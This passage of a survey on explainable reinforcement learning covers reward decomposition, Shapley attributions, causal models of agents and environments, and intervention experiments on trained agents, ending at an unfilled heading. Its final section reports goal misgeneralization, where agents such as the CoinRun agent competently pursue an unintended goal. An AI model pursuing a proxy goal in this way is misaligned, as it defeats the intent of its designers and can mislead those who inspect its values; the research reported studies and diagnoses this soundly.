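Lin and colleagues solved this problem by making the agent calculate its Q-values from the forecasts. A designer chooses a list of features $F$ that people understand. One network forecasts how much of each feature will accumulate, and a second network, $\hat C$, turns the forecasts into a Q-value:

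$$Q_F^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tF(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

They call this an *embedded self-prediction* model, because the agent forecasts the results of its own policy. For Tug of War, they use 17 features. Twelve record the damage that each of three types of soldier does to each of the four bases. Four record which base is weakest at the end, and the last records whether the game reaches 40 rounds.

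The second network takes only the forecasts as input, so the agent can prefer one action to another only if its forecasts for them differ. Training on reward adjusts only the second network, while the first is trained only to forecast accurately. If reward also trained the first network, it could learn to pass on useful information that had nothing to do with the names of the features.

Reward decomposition is a special case in which the features are the types of reward and $\hat C$ adds them up. In general, $\hat C$ is a neural network, and one can't read each forecast's contribution directly from it. Lin and colleagues used *integrated gradients*, a method that starts with the forecasts for the rejected action $b$ and moves them gradually to those for the chosen action $a$. Along the way, it averages how sensitive $\hat C$ is to each forecast. If $x^a$ and $x^b$ are the two lists of forecasts,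 then

$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial x_i}\big(x^b+\alpha(x^a-x^b)\big)\,d\alpha,\qquad \hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,b)=\sum_i\theta_i\,(x^a_i-x^b_i)$$

Suppose the agent makes only two forecasts, the chance that its own bases survive and the chance that an enemy base falls, and multiplies them to get its chance of winning. For the top lane the forecasts are 0.9 and 0.6, which gives 0.54. For the bottom lane they are 0.5 and 0.4, which gives 0.20. Along a straight line from the bottom-lane forecasts to the top-lane forecasts, the chance that an enemy base falls averages 0.5, so the gain of 0.4 in survival contributes $0.5\times0.4=0.20$. Survival averages 0.7, so the gain of 0.2 in the chance that an enemy base falls contributes $0.7\times0.2=0.14$. The two contributions add up to the full difference of 0.34. The sum is exact in theory, but approximating the integral on a computer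 introduces a small error.

Over ten training runs each on cart-pole and Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues found no statistical difference in performance between these agents and ordinary deep Q-networks by the end of training. In Tug of War, the agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it trained with, and it was more stable than the ordinary agents. An agent with the same two networks but no training in forecasting failed to learn, probably because all its information about the game had to pass through 17 numbers that had no assigned meaning.

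In one game, enemy units called Immortals were attacking the top lane, and the agent bought soldiers to defend it. The largest contribution came from the damage that Immortals would do to the top base. The agent predicted 80% damage if it built in the bottom lane and almost none if it defended the top.

The agent lost another game, against an unfamiliar opponent. A large force was attacking its bottom base, and it had enough money to defend, but it added only one building there. The contributions showed that it saved money because it predicted later gains from attacking in the top lane. It correctly predicted that more buildings would protect the bottom base, but this contributed less to its decision than the predicted gains in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that its training opponent had probably never beaten it with an attack like the one on the bottom base, and they suggested training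 it against more varied opponents.

So these explanations can expose a bad forecast or a bad weighting of good forecasts. Like an RDX, they don't explain how the network computes its numbers, and they depend on the designer choosing features that matter. As with drQ, the proof that training converges covers only the tabular version.

### By learned parts of the state

A designer may not know which features to choose. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn the parts instead. Their system places several *masks* over the agent's view of the game. Each mask keeps some of the image and hides the rest, and a network predicts one share of the reward from what is left. Many splits of a reward add up correctly, including one that gives the whole reward to one mask and nothing to the others. Training therefore imposes four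 conditions:

- Irrelevant details must not affect the result. Lu and colleagues disturb the score displayed on the screen and penalise the system if its internal description of the image changes.
- The masked parts must together contain enough information to predict the reward.
- Each part must contain as little information as possible.
- Different parts must overlap as little as possible.

Lu and colleagues describe the parts as causes in a structural causal model, a set of equations for how variables determine one another. But only the first condition involves changing something and checking the effect, and the designer has to know in advance that the score is irrelevant. The other conditions concern how much information the parts carry, which does not by itself show what causes what.

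They tested two versions. R-Mask learns the shares from the total reward, but its agent still chooses actions from the full image. Q-Mask requires the true reward for each type, and each of its component Q-values depends only on the masked image. The table compares the game scores of both versions with those of a standard deep Q-network and ordinary reward decomposition.

| Game | Deep Q-network | Reward decomposition | R-Mask | Q-Mask |
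| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 8,338 | 7,881 | 8,671 | 8,079 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,132 | 5,810 | 6,962 | 5,818 |

Lu and colleagues call this a rough comparison and give no measure of variation for these scores. Elsewhere they describe R-Mask's return as slightly lower than reward decomposition's, so its lead may not mean much.

R-Mask's shares add up only approximately. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state where it did both, R-Mask predicted 0.827 and 0.199, a total of 1.026 instead of 0.95.

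The parts can be wrong even when the total is correct. In a small grid with a treasure that gives 2 points and a monster that takes away 2, R-Mask predicted a total of 1.998 for stepping onto the treasure, made up of 2.288 for the treasure and −0.29 for the monster, although the monster had nothing to do with that move. Q-Mask separated the two much better in this grid, but it learned from the true rewards for each.

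R-Mask's masks may also leave out things the agent relies on. When Lu and colleagues gave the agent only the masked parts of the image, it made the same choice as with the full image in 85% of cases in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. So about a third of its choices in Ms. Pac-Man depended on something outside the masks or on how the masks altered the image. The masks for ghosts and energy pills were often alike in Ms. Pac-Man, probably because Pac-Man has to eat a pill before it can eat a ghost.

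This method would not help with Tug of War because it assumes that the reward comes from several sources, even if nobody has listed them. Lu and colleagues leave tasks with a single source to future work.

### By what the agent observes

One can also divide a number among the agent's inputs, whether or not the reward has parts. *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, do this by adding the inputs one at a time and recording how much each one changes the number. The order matters, so the method averages over all possible orders. For $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

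$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the number one gets when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The shares always add up to the difference between knowing every input and knowing none.

In Tug of War, the credit each of the two forecasts gets depends on which one changes first. Raising the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.16 to the chance of winning if it happens first and 0.24 if it happens second. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.20, the same as its share under integrated gradients, although the two methods can disagree for more complicated functions.

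The explanation depends on which quantity is divided. Suppose a car is behind a lorry and exactly one neighbouring lane is free, equally often the left or the right. Moving into the free lane is worth 6 points either way. Dividing the probability of moving left gives all the credit to the position of the free lane, because it changes that probability from an average of 50% to 0 or 100%. Dividing the value of the state gives the same input no credit, because the state is worth 6 on either side. Dividing the return that the car would actually earn with or without the input gives it credit again, because a car that couldn't detect which lane was free would often hit something. So an input can be decisive for the action and the actual return but irrelevant to the value of the state.

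*TalkToAgent*, a system that uses language models to answer questions about trained agents, splits the action instead of its value. Its agent controls two pumps that supply four connected water tanks and has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. The system uses DeepSHAP, a fast method for estimating Shapley values in neural networks, to divide each pump's setting among six inputs. At one moment, the error in the second tank's level contributed +5.8 to the first pump's setting, more than any other input. These contributions indicate which inputs influenced the action, but not how much reward the agent expected from it.

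DeepSHAP analyses a finished policy, so it doesn't affect the return. Its shares are estimates and are easy to get wrong. After the researchers corrected an error in their DeepSHAP code, their results differed slightly from those in their main figure.

Calculating Shapley values also requires deciding how to represent an unknown input. DeepSHAP compares each input with its average, which can produce impossible situations. For example, a car might be positioned right behind the lorry but have an average distance from it. Such a combination may never have appeared in training, so the network's output for it may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

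### By rewriting the reward code

Sometimes the reward does have parts, but the program returns only their total. The code for the water tanks, for example, returns a single number:

$$r_t=-\big[100\,e_{1,t}^2+100\,e_{2,t}^2+\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|^2\big]$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two lower tanks, and $u$ is the list of pump settings. *TalkToAgent*'s language model rewrites such code to return each term separately. The system then runs the policy in a simulator and plots each term over time. In one case, the plots showed the agent first reducing the large error in the second tank and then reducing both errors together.

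The agent stays the same, so its return does too. If the new code is correct, the three terms add up exactly to the reward at every step. Summed over a simulated run, they only approximate the Q-value, because a single run has limited length and cannot capture every possible future.

The language model can also write faulty code. If the code crashes, a second model suggests a correction and the first tries again. But code that leaves out one of the factors of 100 would still run, and it would make that tank's error look a hundred times less important. A third model checks for code that runs but does the wrong thing, though its instructions cover only a different task, writing alternative policies. The researchers report that the system chooses the right explanation tool for about 97% of questions, but not how often it splits a reward correctly.

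Comparing the new total with the original reward would catch the missing factor, but some rewards have several splits that pass this test. Suppose the penalty were $(e_1+e_2)^2$, with an error of 1 in the first tank and 2 in the second. The penalty is 9, of which 1 comes from the first error alone, 4 from the second alone and 4 from the two together. A language model could give the shared 4 to the first tank, for a split of 5 and 4, or to the second, for a split of 1 and 8. Both splits add up to 9, but the first tank matters more in one and the second tank matters more in the other.

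## How does a causal model of the environment answer "why" and "why not"?

The three terms of the water-tank reward show how much reward the agent loses for each error, but not how turning up a pump changes the level in a tank. A causal model of the environment shows such connections by linking an action to the variables the action changes, and those to further variables, until the chain reaches a reward.

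### Structural causal models

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, introduce structural causal models with an example about sailors. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, and vitamin C prevents scurvy. Formally, the model is a tuple $(V, U, F, P(U))$. $V$ contains the variables the model accounts for, here fruit, vitamin C and scurvy. $U$ contains outside influences, which usually nobody observes, and $P(U)$ gives their probabilities. $F$ contains one equation for each variable in $V$:

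$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}(V_i),\, U_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(V_i)$, the *parents* of $V_i$, are its direct causes. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to $V_i$. It has no arrow from fruit to scurvy, because fruit protects sailors only through vitamin C.

An intervention replaces one equation. If every sailor is made to eat fruit, the equation for fruit becomes "fruit = yes" and the other two stay the same. A counterfactual also holds fixed the outside influences in a particular case. Suppose sailors get scurvy only if they lack vitamin C and are susceptible to the disease. A sailor who ate only meat and got scurvy must have been susceptible. To find out whether fruit would have prevented his scurvy, one keeps him susceptible, changes his diet and recalculates. He then gets enough vitamin C and stays healthy.

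### A separate equation for each action

In a strategy game, the factors that determine an army's size depend on the player's action. The action influence model, which Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, therefore gives each variable $X$ a separate equation $F_{X,a}$ for each action $a$ that affects it. Each arrow in the model's graph is labelled with its action, and the variables with no outgoing arrows are the rewards.

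The main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack. Let $S$ be the number of supply depots (not the set of states, as earlier), $B$ the number of barracks and $N$ the number of soldiers. When the agent trains marines, the size of its army depends on the first two:

$$N = F_{N,\text{train}}(S, B)$$

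Barracks produce the marines, and the number of supply depots limits how many the agent can have. When the agent attacks, its army destroys enemy units and buildings, which earns reward.

Setting up the explanations takes three phases:

1. A person draws the graph, deciding which variables affect which under each action.
2. Regression learns the equations from recorded play, in batches of 5,000 steps.
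3. When someone asks a question, software finds the relevant chain in the graph, fills in the current values and puts the result into a sentence template.

Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of causes by hand much more easily than they can build a full model of a game. The equations can also be rough, because they only need to be good enough for explanations. Linear regression learned the StarCraft II equations in 0.14 seconds.

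### From a chain to a sentence

A *complete* explanation lists every variable between the action and the reward. For the car that swerves, these are the lane, the gap ahead and the speed, followed by the reward for speed. Such explanations soon become too long. A *minimally complete* explanation includes only the variable that the action changes first, the immediate causes of the reward, and the reward itself, so for the swerve it leaves out the gap. For building a supply depot, it consists of the number of depots, the size of the army and the destruction of enemy units and buildings.

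To answer a "why not" question, the method compares the causal chain of the action taken with that of the action the person asked about. The *contrastive* explanation includes only the variables whose values differ between the two chains, together with the rewards.

Suppose the agent has built a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The actual state has one depot ($S = 1$), and the model's equations give three ($S = 3$) as the number at which the agent would choose barracks. The template turns this contrast into the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

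The sentence leaves out both numbers and the army, which is why depots help to destroy anything. Madumal and colleagues showed people a drawing of the relevant part of the graph alongside the text, which supplies some of the missing information.

The 3 also falls short of a true counterfactual. The calculation for the sailor kept whatever was special about his case, but an action influence model takes all its variables from the observed state and ignores outside influences. Its equations therefore predict what usually happens rather than what would have happened in this particular game. Because the equations come from the agent's own play, the "optimal" number of depots may be just the number this agent usually has.

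### How well the model predicts the agent

The same equations can predict the agent's next action. For each action, the model takes the variable that the action affects and compares its current value with the value the equation gives. It then predicts the action with the largest gap, assuming that the agent will correct whatever is furthest from where it should be. For example, if the agent has one depot but should have three, and this is the largest gap, it will probably build a depot.

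In StarCraft II, these predictions were right 91.4% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the type of regression. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, they were right about 57% of the time. Madumal and colleagues attribute the poor result to the robot's continuous actions, which their model cannot represent accurately. Accuracy on four other tasks fell between the two. The published comparison has no simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action, which makes the figures harder to judge.

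### Is the chain the agent's reason?

The main objection to these explanations accepts that the chain is true and denies that it explains the choice:

1. The graph and its equations describe what happens in the game after each action.
2. These effects are the same whatever led to the action. A supply depot makes room for a larger army whether a neural network, a script or a coin toss ordered it.
3. Two agents that build a depot in the same state for different reasons therefore receive the same explanation.
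4. An explanation of why an agent chose an action should differ between agents that chose it for different reasons.

So the chain alone cannot explain the choice. If a script built a depot every thirty seconds without checking anything else, the template would still produce a sentence about the goal of destroying enemy units, although the script has no such goal. That purpose comes from the template's words "the goal is", and the model includes no test for it.

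Madumal and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism of their earlier method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They write that the method's equations model the environment, and so explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

Unlike the script, a trained agent learned from reward, so if depots lead to reward, that is probably part of why training favoured building them. The causal chain therefore helps explain how the policy arose, but it does not show what triggers the action now. For the Pong agent that copied its opponent's paddle, a causal chain from its own paddle to the ball to the score would be correct but would leave out the agent's dependence on the opponent.

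Another reply is that the causal model predicts the agent's actions well in StarCraft II. Its predictions are based on shortages of depots or barracks, so we would expect them to be poor if the actions had nothing to do with shortages. This accuracy is evidence that shortages and actions are correlated. But a script that builds depots on a fixed schedule could be just as predictable, because the number of depots would rise steadily with time. The reply also offers little support in BipedalWalker, where accuracy is low.

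The "why not" answer is easier to prove wrong than the "why" answer. Depots make room for soldiers in StarCraft II whatever the agent does, but the claim that the agent would have built barracks if it had had three depots is about the agent, and someone could test it by putting the agent in that state.

### Adding a model of the policy

*Distal Explanations* adds a small decision tree, trained on recorded states and actions to imitate the agent. The tree has at most as many leaves as the game has actions, so the StarCraft II tree has no more than three tests. To explain an action, the method takes the variables the tree tested on the path to that action, keeps those that are also on the action's causal chain, and adds the rewards.

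Answers to "why not" questions now depend on the tree's thresholds. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot because it has at most five soldiers and more than two barracks. To explain why it did not build barracks, the algorithm lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just below the threshold, and finds that the tree then chooses to build barracks. The answer is that the agent already has three barracks and would have built another if it had had two or fewer. With the earlier method, the answer to the same question was a shortage of depots. The two examples may come from different moments in play, but they show how much the answer can depend on whether one models the game or the policy.

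The trees also predicted the agents better. The table gives the percentage of actions that each model predicted correctly.

| Task | Action influence model | Small tree | Tree of unlimited size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 81.6–86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 57.8–69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 67.9–74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 63.7–72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.4–56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
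| StarCraft II | 91.4–94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The small tree has one test in cart-pole and at most three in StarCraft II. When so few tests reproduce 97% of an agent's choices, the agent must behave very regularly, which may also explain why the action influence model did well in StarCraft II. In Lunar Lander, a more demanding task, the tree was hardly better than the best causal model.

The step that combines the tree with the causal chain has a serious weakness. It removes, as causally irrelevant to the action, any variable that the tree tests but that is not on the chain. The agent's choice may still depend on a variable that is irrelevant in the game. For example, a tree copied from the Pong agent would test the height of the opponent's paddle. The agent's movements do not affect that height, so this step would remove it, and the explanation would omit the one fact that revealed the fault.

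"Distal" refers to a later action that the present one makes possible. When Madumal and colleagues asked 30 people to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words, many of the 240 answers mentioned what the agent would do next, for example that it builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. The method therefore uses a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict the later action. In one example, the agent trains marines because its army is below the optimal 18 and more marines will enable it to attack. It is unclear where the 18 comes from, because the agent has 10 soldiers and the tree supplies 5 as the contrasting value.

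A more direct answer to the objection is a causal model of the decision itself. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) presents one for agents that calculate their policy from a known Markov decision process. The model is a graph of that calculation. Its inputs are parts of the decision process, such as features of the state, and its last layer has a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, which records whether the policy takes that action in that state. Changing an input and passing the new value through the graph shows whether the action changes.

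Suppose the expected collision penalty for the car behind the lorry rises from 3 points to 6. Swerving is then worth only 3, less than the 4 for staying behind the lorry permanently, so the recalculated policy is to stay. The low collision penalty is therefore a cause of the swerve. It is also the agent's actual reason if the agent does this calculation, but a network trained by trial and error doesn't. The graph also grows quickly, since 1,000 states and five actions require 5,000 variables in the last layer.

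### Learning the graph from play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, replace the hand-drawn graph with one that software learns from recorded play. Their graph links the variables and actions at one step to the variables at the next. It contains an arrow from $u_i$ to $v_j$ if $u_i$ still carries information about $v_j$ once all the other present variables are known:

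$$u_i \to v_j \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of", and $u_{-i}$ stands for all the present variables except $u_i$. For example, an agent that keeps building supply depots will have more of them later in the game, so the time predicts the number of depots. But given the current number and the agent's action, the time adds nothing to the prediction, so the test leaves out the arrow from time to depots. Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds the right graph if the next values arise independently of one another and no two influences cancel out.

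Learning a separate graph for each action would split the data into small portions, and it would be impossible for continuous actions. The method therefore learns a single graph and then works out which arrows matter under each action. A neural network predicts each variable from its parents and gives every parent an *attention weight*, which sets how much that parent contributes:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q)}{1 + \sum_{m} \exp(k_m \cdot q)}$$

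The vector $q$ depends only on the action, $k_i$ is a learned vector for parent $i$, and the sum runs over the parents that are state variables. The 1 in the denominator represents the action's own contribution. If two parents have exponentials of 6 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.125, and the action gets the remaining 0.125. Keeping only the arrows whose weight is above a chosen threshold for each action gives an action influence model without anyone having to draw it by hand.

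To explain an action, the software simulates the next few steps with the learned model and the agent's policy, then marks every path from the present state to a reward. In one StarCraft II task, the agent had to produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. In an explanation of why it built supply depots, the number of depots rose from 7 to 11, then barracks rose from 1 to 6, and after four steps marines had risen from 0 to 6. The minimally complete version mentions only the marines and the reward of 6. Because the policy chooses the later actions in the simulation, this chain describes what would follow for this agent, but it doesn't show what made the agent choose the first action.

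Yu and colleagues tested the learned dependencies in a small synthetic environment with misleading correlations, where they knew the true causes. Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for separate graphs and 90.0% for attention weights without the independence tests. In the marine task, attention alone produced explanations such as "the number of depots is 4 because the game time is 140", which gave the time a weight of about 0.78.

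The learned graph also lacked an arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the money. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent had built extra workers too rarely for the data to show the effect. In Lunar Lander, the method found no cause for whether the craft had come to rest, again because the recorded flights included too few examples. Yu and colleagues conclude that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the policy, but this does not follow, because a lack of data about an event is little evidence of how much the event matters to the agent.

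A person still has to supply the variables. StarCraft II provides hundreds, too many for the independence tests, so Yu and colleagues chose six. They say the method's main weakness is that it needs a known set of variables.

### Graphs of strategy

When many units act at once, labelling each arrow with one action makes little sense. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) therefore leave actions out of the graphs of strategy in *CausalXRL*. They study MicroRTS, a small strategy game between a blue and a red player. Experts in the game selected the variables, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units.

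For each pair of variables, the method fits a model that predicts the next change in one from the present value of the other, with the remaining variables as controls. The model is BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small trees. If $f$ is the fitted model, $z$ the possible cause and $x$ the controls, the estimated effect is

$$\tau(x) = f(z{=}1,\, x) - f(z{=}0,\, x)$$

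The method adds an arrow to the graph if at least the middle 95% of the estimates lie on the same side of zero. It needs one model for each ordered pair of variables, so the computation grows with the square of the number of variables. Zhang and colleagues built each graph in half a second or less, while two standard methods based on independence tests took up to 8.7 and 23.2 seconds. The effects are causal only if the variables include everything that influences both members of a pair, which the method assumes.

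A global graph summarises all the recorded games, and a local one estimates the strength of each arrow in a single state. In one state, the local graph had a chain from blue barracks to blue ranged units to red heavy units. The last arrow was negative, which suggested that the blue agent could weaken its opponent by building barracks and producing ranged units. In the following steps, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

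To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action to the graph as a variable and predicted it from its parents. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel (two players) | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

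CausalXRL did better than the tree on the three harder tasks and worse on cart-pole. These results are limited evidence for the quality of the explanations. The test covered only cases in which the graph had an arrow leading to the action. The predictions also used variables that the graph does not count as causes, so a high score doesn't show that the causes in the explanation are sufficient to determine the action. The tested graphs also included the action, whereas the strategy graph for MicroRTS links numbers of units. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

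Which arrows appear also depends on the 95% cut-off. Raising it from 90% to 95% removed five arrows from an example graph, including those from blue base to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units, even though bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units under the game's rules. Raising it to 99% removed three more. Two of these linked blue heavy and blue ranged units in both directions, and Zhang and colleagues had interpreted that link as a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

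### What the graph costs

Adding a causal model to an existing policy does not change the policy or its return, unlike replacing the policy's network with a small tree. Yu and colleagues also trained agents on games simulated by their causal model, and the returns were very close to those from dense models, which predict each variable from all the others.

A causal graph takes work to build and may be wrong. Saulières names the need to build the causal model by hand as the shortcoming of distal explanations. Even if the arrows are learned, someone still has to choose the variables. For complex games, Zhang and colleagues propose that several experts suggest variables independently, debate them while consulting recorded games, and then vote.

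A hand-drawn graph also reflects its author's understanding of the game, so its explanations will tend to sound sensible to people who share that understanding, regardless of what the agent is actually doing.

Errors in a causal graph are harder to notice than errors in a readable policy because an agent performs just as well when its graph lacks an arrow, whereas a car driven by a decision tree drives worse if the tree has a bad test. Even training an agent on games simulated with the causal model did not expose the missing arrow between workers and money, since that agent still produced more marines than one trained without any model.

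## How can experiments on the agent show what causes its behaviour?

A causal graph of StarCraft II describes the game, so it can look much the same whichever agent is playing. To find out what a particular agent responds to, an experimenter has to change something in its situation and see whether its action changes.

Recordings of normal play often can't settle this, however many there are. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor that ends in a left and a right turn, with a reward round one of the corners. Throughout training, the floor is blue when the reward is on the left and red when it is on the right. One robot learns to follow the reward and another learns to follow the floor, and each takes the wrong turn 2% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) In the recordings, both robots have

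$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{reward left})=0.98$$

Now let the experimenter toss a coin to place the reward, whatever the colour of the floor. The interventional probability averages over the two floor colours $f$, each of which occurs half the time:

$$P(\text{left}\mid do(\text{reward left}))=\sum_f P(\text{left}\mid f,\text{reward left})\,P(f)$$

For the robot that follows the reward, this is $0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.98=0.98$. For the robot that follows the floor, it is $0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.02=0.50$.

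To use the formula, we need to know how often the robot turns left when the reward is on the left and the floor is red. That combination never occurred in training, so the recordings don't contain this number and no statistical adjustment can supply it. Someone has to measure it by laying a red floor, putting the reward on the left and running the robot.

### Six experiments in a simulator

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran this test and five others on trained agents in small grid worlds. They treat the agent and its environment as a single causal system:

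$$w_t=W(w_{t-1},a_{t-1},\omega),\quad o_t=O(w_t,\omega),\quad m_t=M(m_{t-1},o_t,\omega),\quad a_t=A(m_t,\omega)$$

The world state $w_t$ depends on the previous state and action, and determines the observation $o_t$. The observation updates the agent's memory $m_t$, which determines the action $a_t$. The random seed $\omega$ fixes every chance event, so the simulator can repeat a run exactly. The analyst can rewind to any step, change one thing and let the run continue as a new branch.

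These equations are too detailed to serve as an explanation, so the analyst picks two or three meaningful variables, such as the floor type, the position of the reward and the final turn. The analyst then estimates a small causal model of them, typically from about 1,000 runs. Each estimate starts with one imaginary case of every outcome. If the same outcome occurs in all of 250 runs, its estimated probability is therefore $251/252$, or 0.996, a value that appears often in the results.

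The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with a pill at one end and a floor of grass or sand. Agent A had trained only on mazes where the floor type matched the pill's position, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and position. In mazes like those A had trained on, both agents reached the pill at least 98.7% of the time. When the analyst placed the pill independently of the floor, B still reached it 99.6% of the time, but A's success rate fell to 53.6% when the pill was on the left and 47.3% when it was on the right. When the analyst changed the floor instead, A changed the direction it turned to match the floor, and B did not.

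The second experiment tested whether agents remember a cue or store it in their surroundings. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the far end, where the tile was out of sight. Two agents turned the right way at least 97.7% of the time, although one had no internal memory. Both walked on the side of the corridor that matched the cue, so the analyst could not tell them apart by watching them. The analyst then pushed each agent to the opposite wall before the turn. The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The agent without memory did so 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other, because its position had been its only record of the cue.

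In the third, an agent trained with rewards only in the southern quarter of a room. Its success rate was 96.5% in an ordinary test with rewards in the same quarter. When the analyst moved the reward, the rate fell to 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. An agent trained on the whole room scored about 98.5% or more everywhere.

In the fourth experiment, two rooms each held a red and a green pill, and one of two gates opened at random. An unknown agent went through the open gate and took the red pill. The counterfactual question was whether it would have taken red in the other room. One could check by rewinding a simulator and rerunning the agent, but Déletang and colleagues assumed they had access to neither. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, gave the two types equal odds, and calculated a 99.2% chance that the unknown agent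 would have taken red again. This answer assumes there are only two types, which excludes an agent that prefers red in one room and green in the other.

In the fifth, a red and a blue agent stepped left or right at the same moment. One chose at random and the other copied it, with occasional random steps. Under observation alone, the chance that blue was the leader stayed at 50%, whatever the agents did. When red was forced to go left, that chance rose to 82.3% if blue went right and fell to 36.1% if blue went left. The second result is weak evidence because a leading blue would go left half the time anyway. By the same arithmetic, if red's move were forced five times and blue matched it every time, the chance would fall to about 5%.

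The last experiment traced a chain of causes. A reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and the agent needed a key to open it. Agent A had trained with open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. The table gives the probability of reaching the reward.

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent took the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Agent did not take the key | 0.989 | 0.445 |
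| Analyst made it take the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Analyst stopped it taking the key | 0.497 | 0.334 |

Agent A's success halved when the analyst withheld the key whether or not the door was open. The first two rows show no such effect because the door was almost always open when A left the key behind.

The other link in the chain runs from the door to the key. A took the key 99.8% of the time when the door was closed and 51.3% when it was open, while B took it almost always. To combine the links, Déletang and colleagues calculate

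$$f(d)=\sum_k P(\text{reward}\mid do(\text{key}=k))\,P(\text{key}=k\mid do(\text{door}=d))$$

For agent A, this gives 0.978 for a closed door and 0.744 for an open one. The second number is how often A would reach the reward if it always decided about the key as if the door were open, in a world where the door is often closed. When the door is actually open, A reaches the reward 99.5% of the time. The difference of 0.234 measures how much the door affects success through A's decision about the key. For B, the difference is 0.001.

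Déletang and colleagues designed both the training and the tests, so they knew which variable to change each time. They acknowledge that a confounder such as the floor would be much harder to spot in a complicated world, and that it is unclear how to automate the search for hypotheses. They also report no confidence intervals.

### When training hides the goal

Agent A in the first maze failed because its training rewarded two different rules equally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in larger games. *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It earns little of the intended reward, although its behaviour would score highly on a different reward.

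Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so it was not completely indifferent to coins.

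Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, since an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese was placed across quite a large region during training.

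An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed one key for each. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location was more than 99.9% likely to be goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

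Even when an agent clearly has a wrong goal, finding out which one takes another experiment. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" both explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates values during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. Someone relying on the critic's values to explain the policy would therefore have wrongly concluded that its goal was the wall.

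A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), proposes a remedy in which the agent keeps learning on levels with moved coins but receives no information about reward there.

### Testing for causal confusion before deployment

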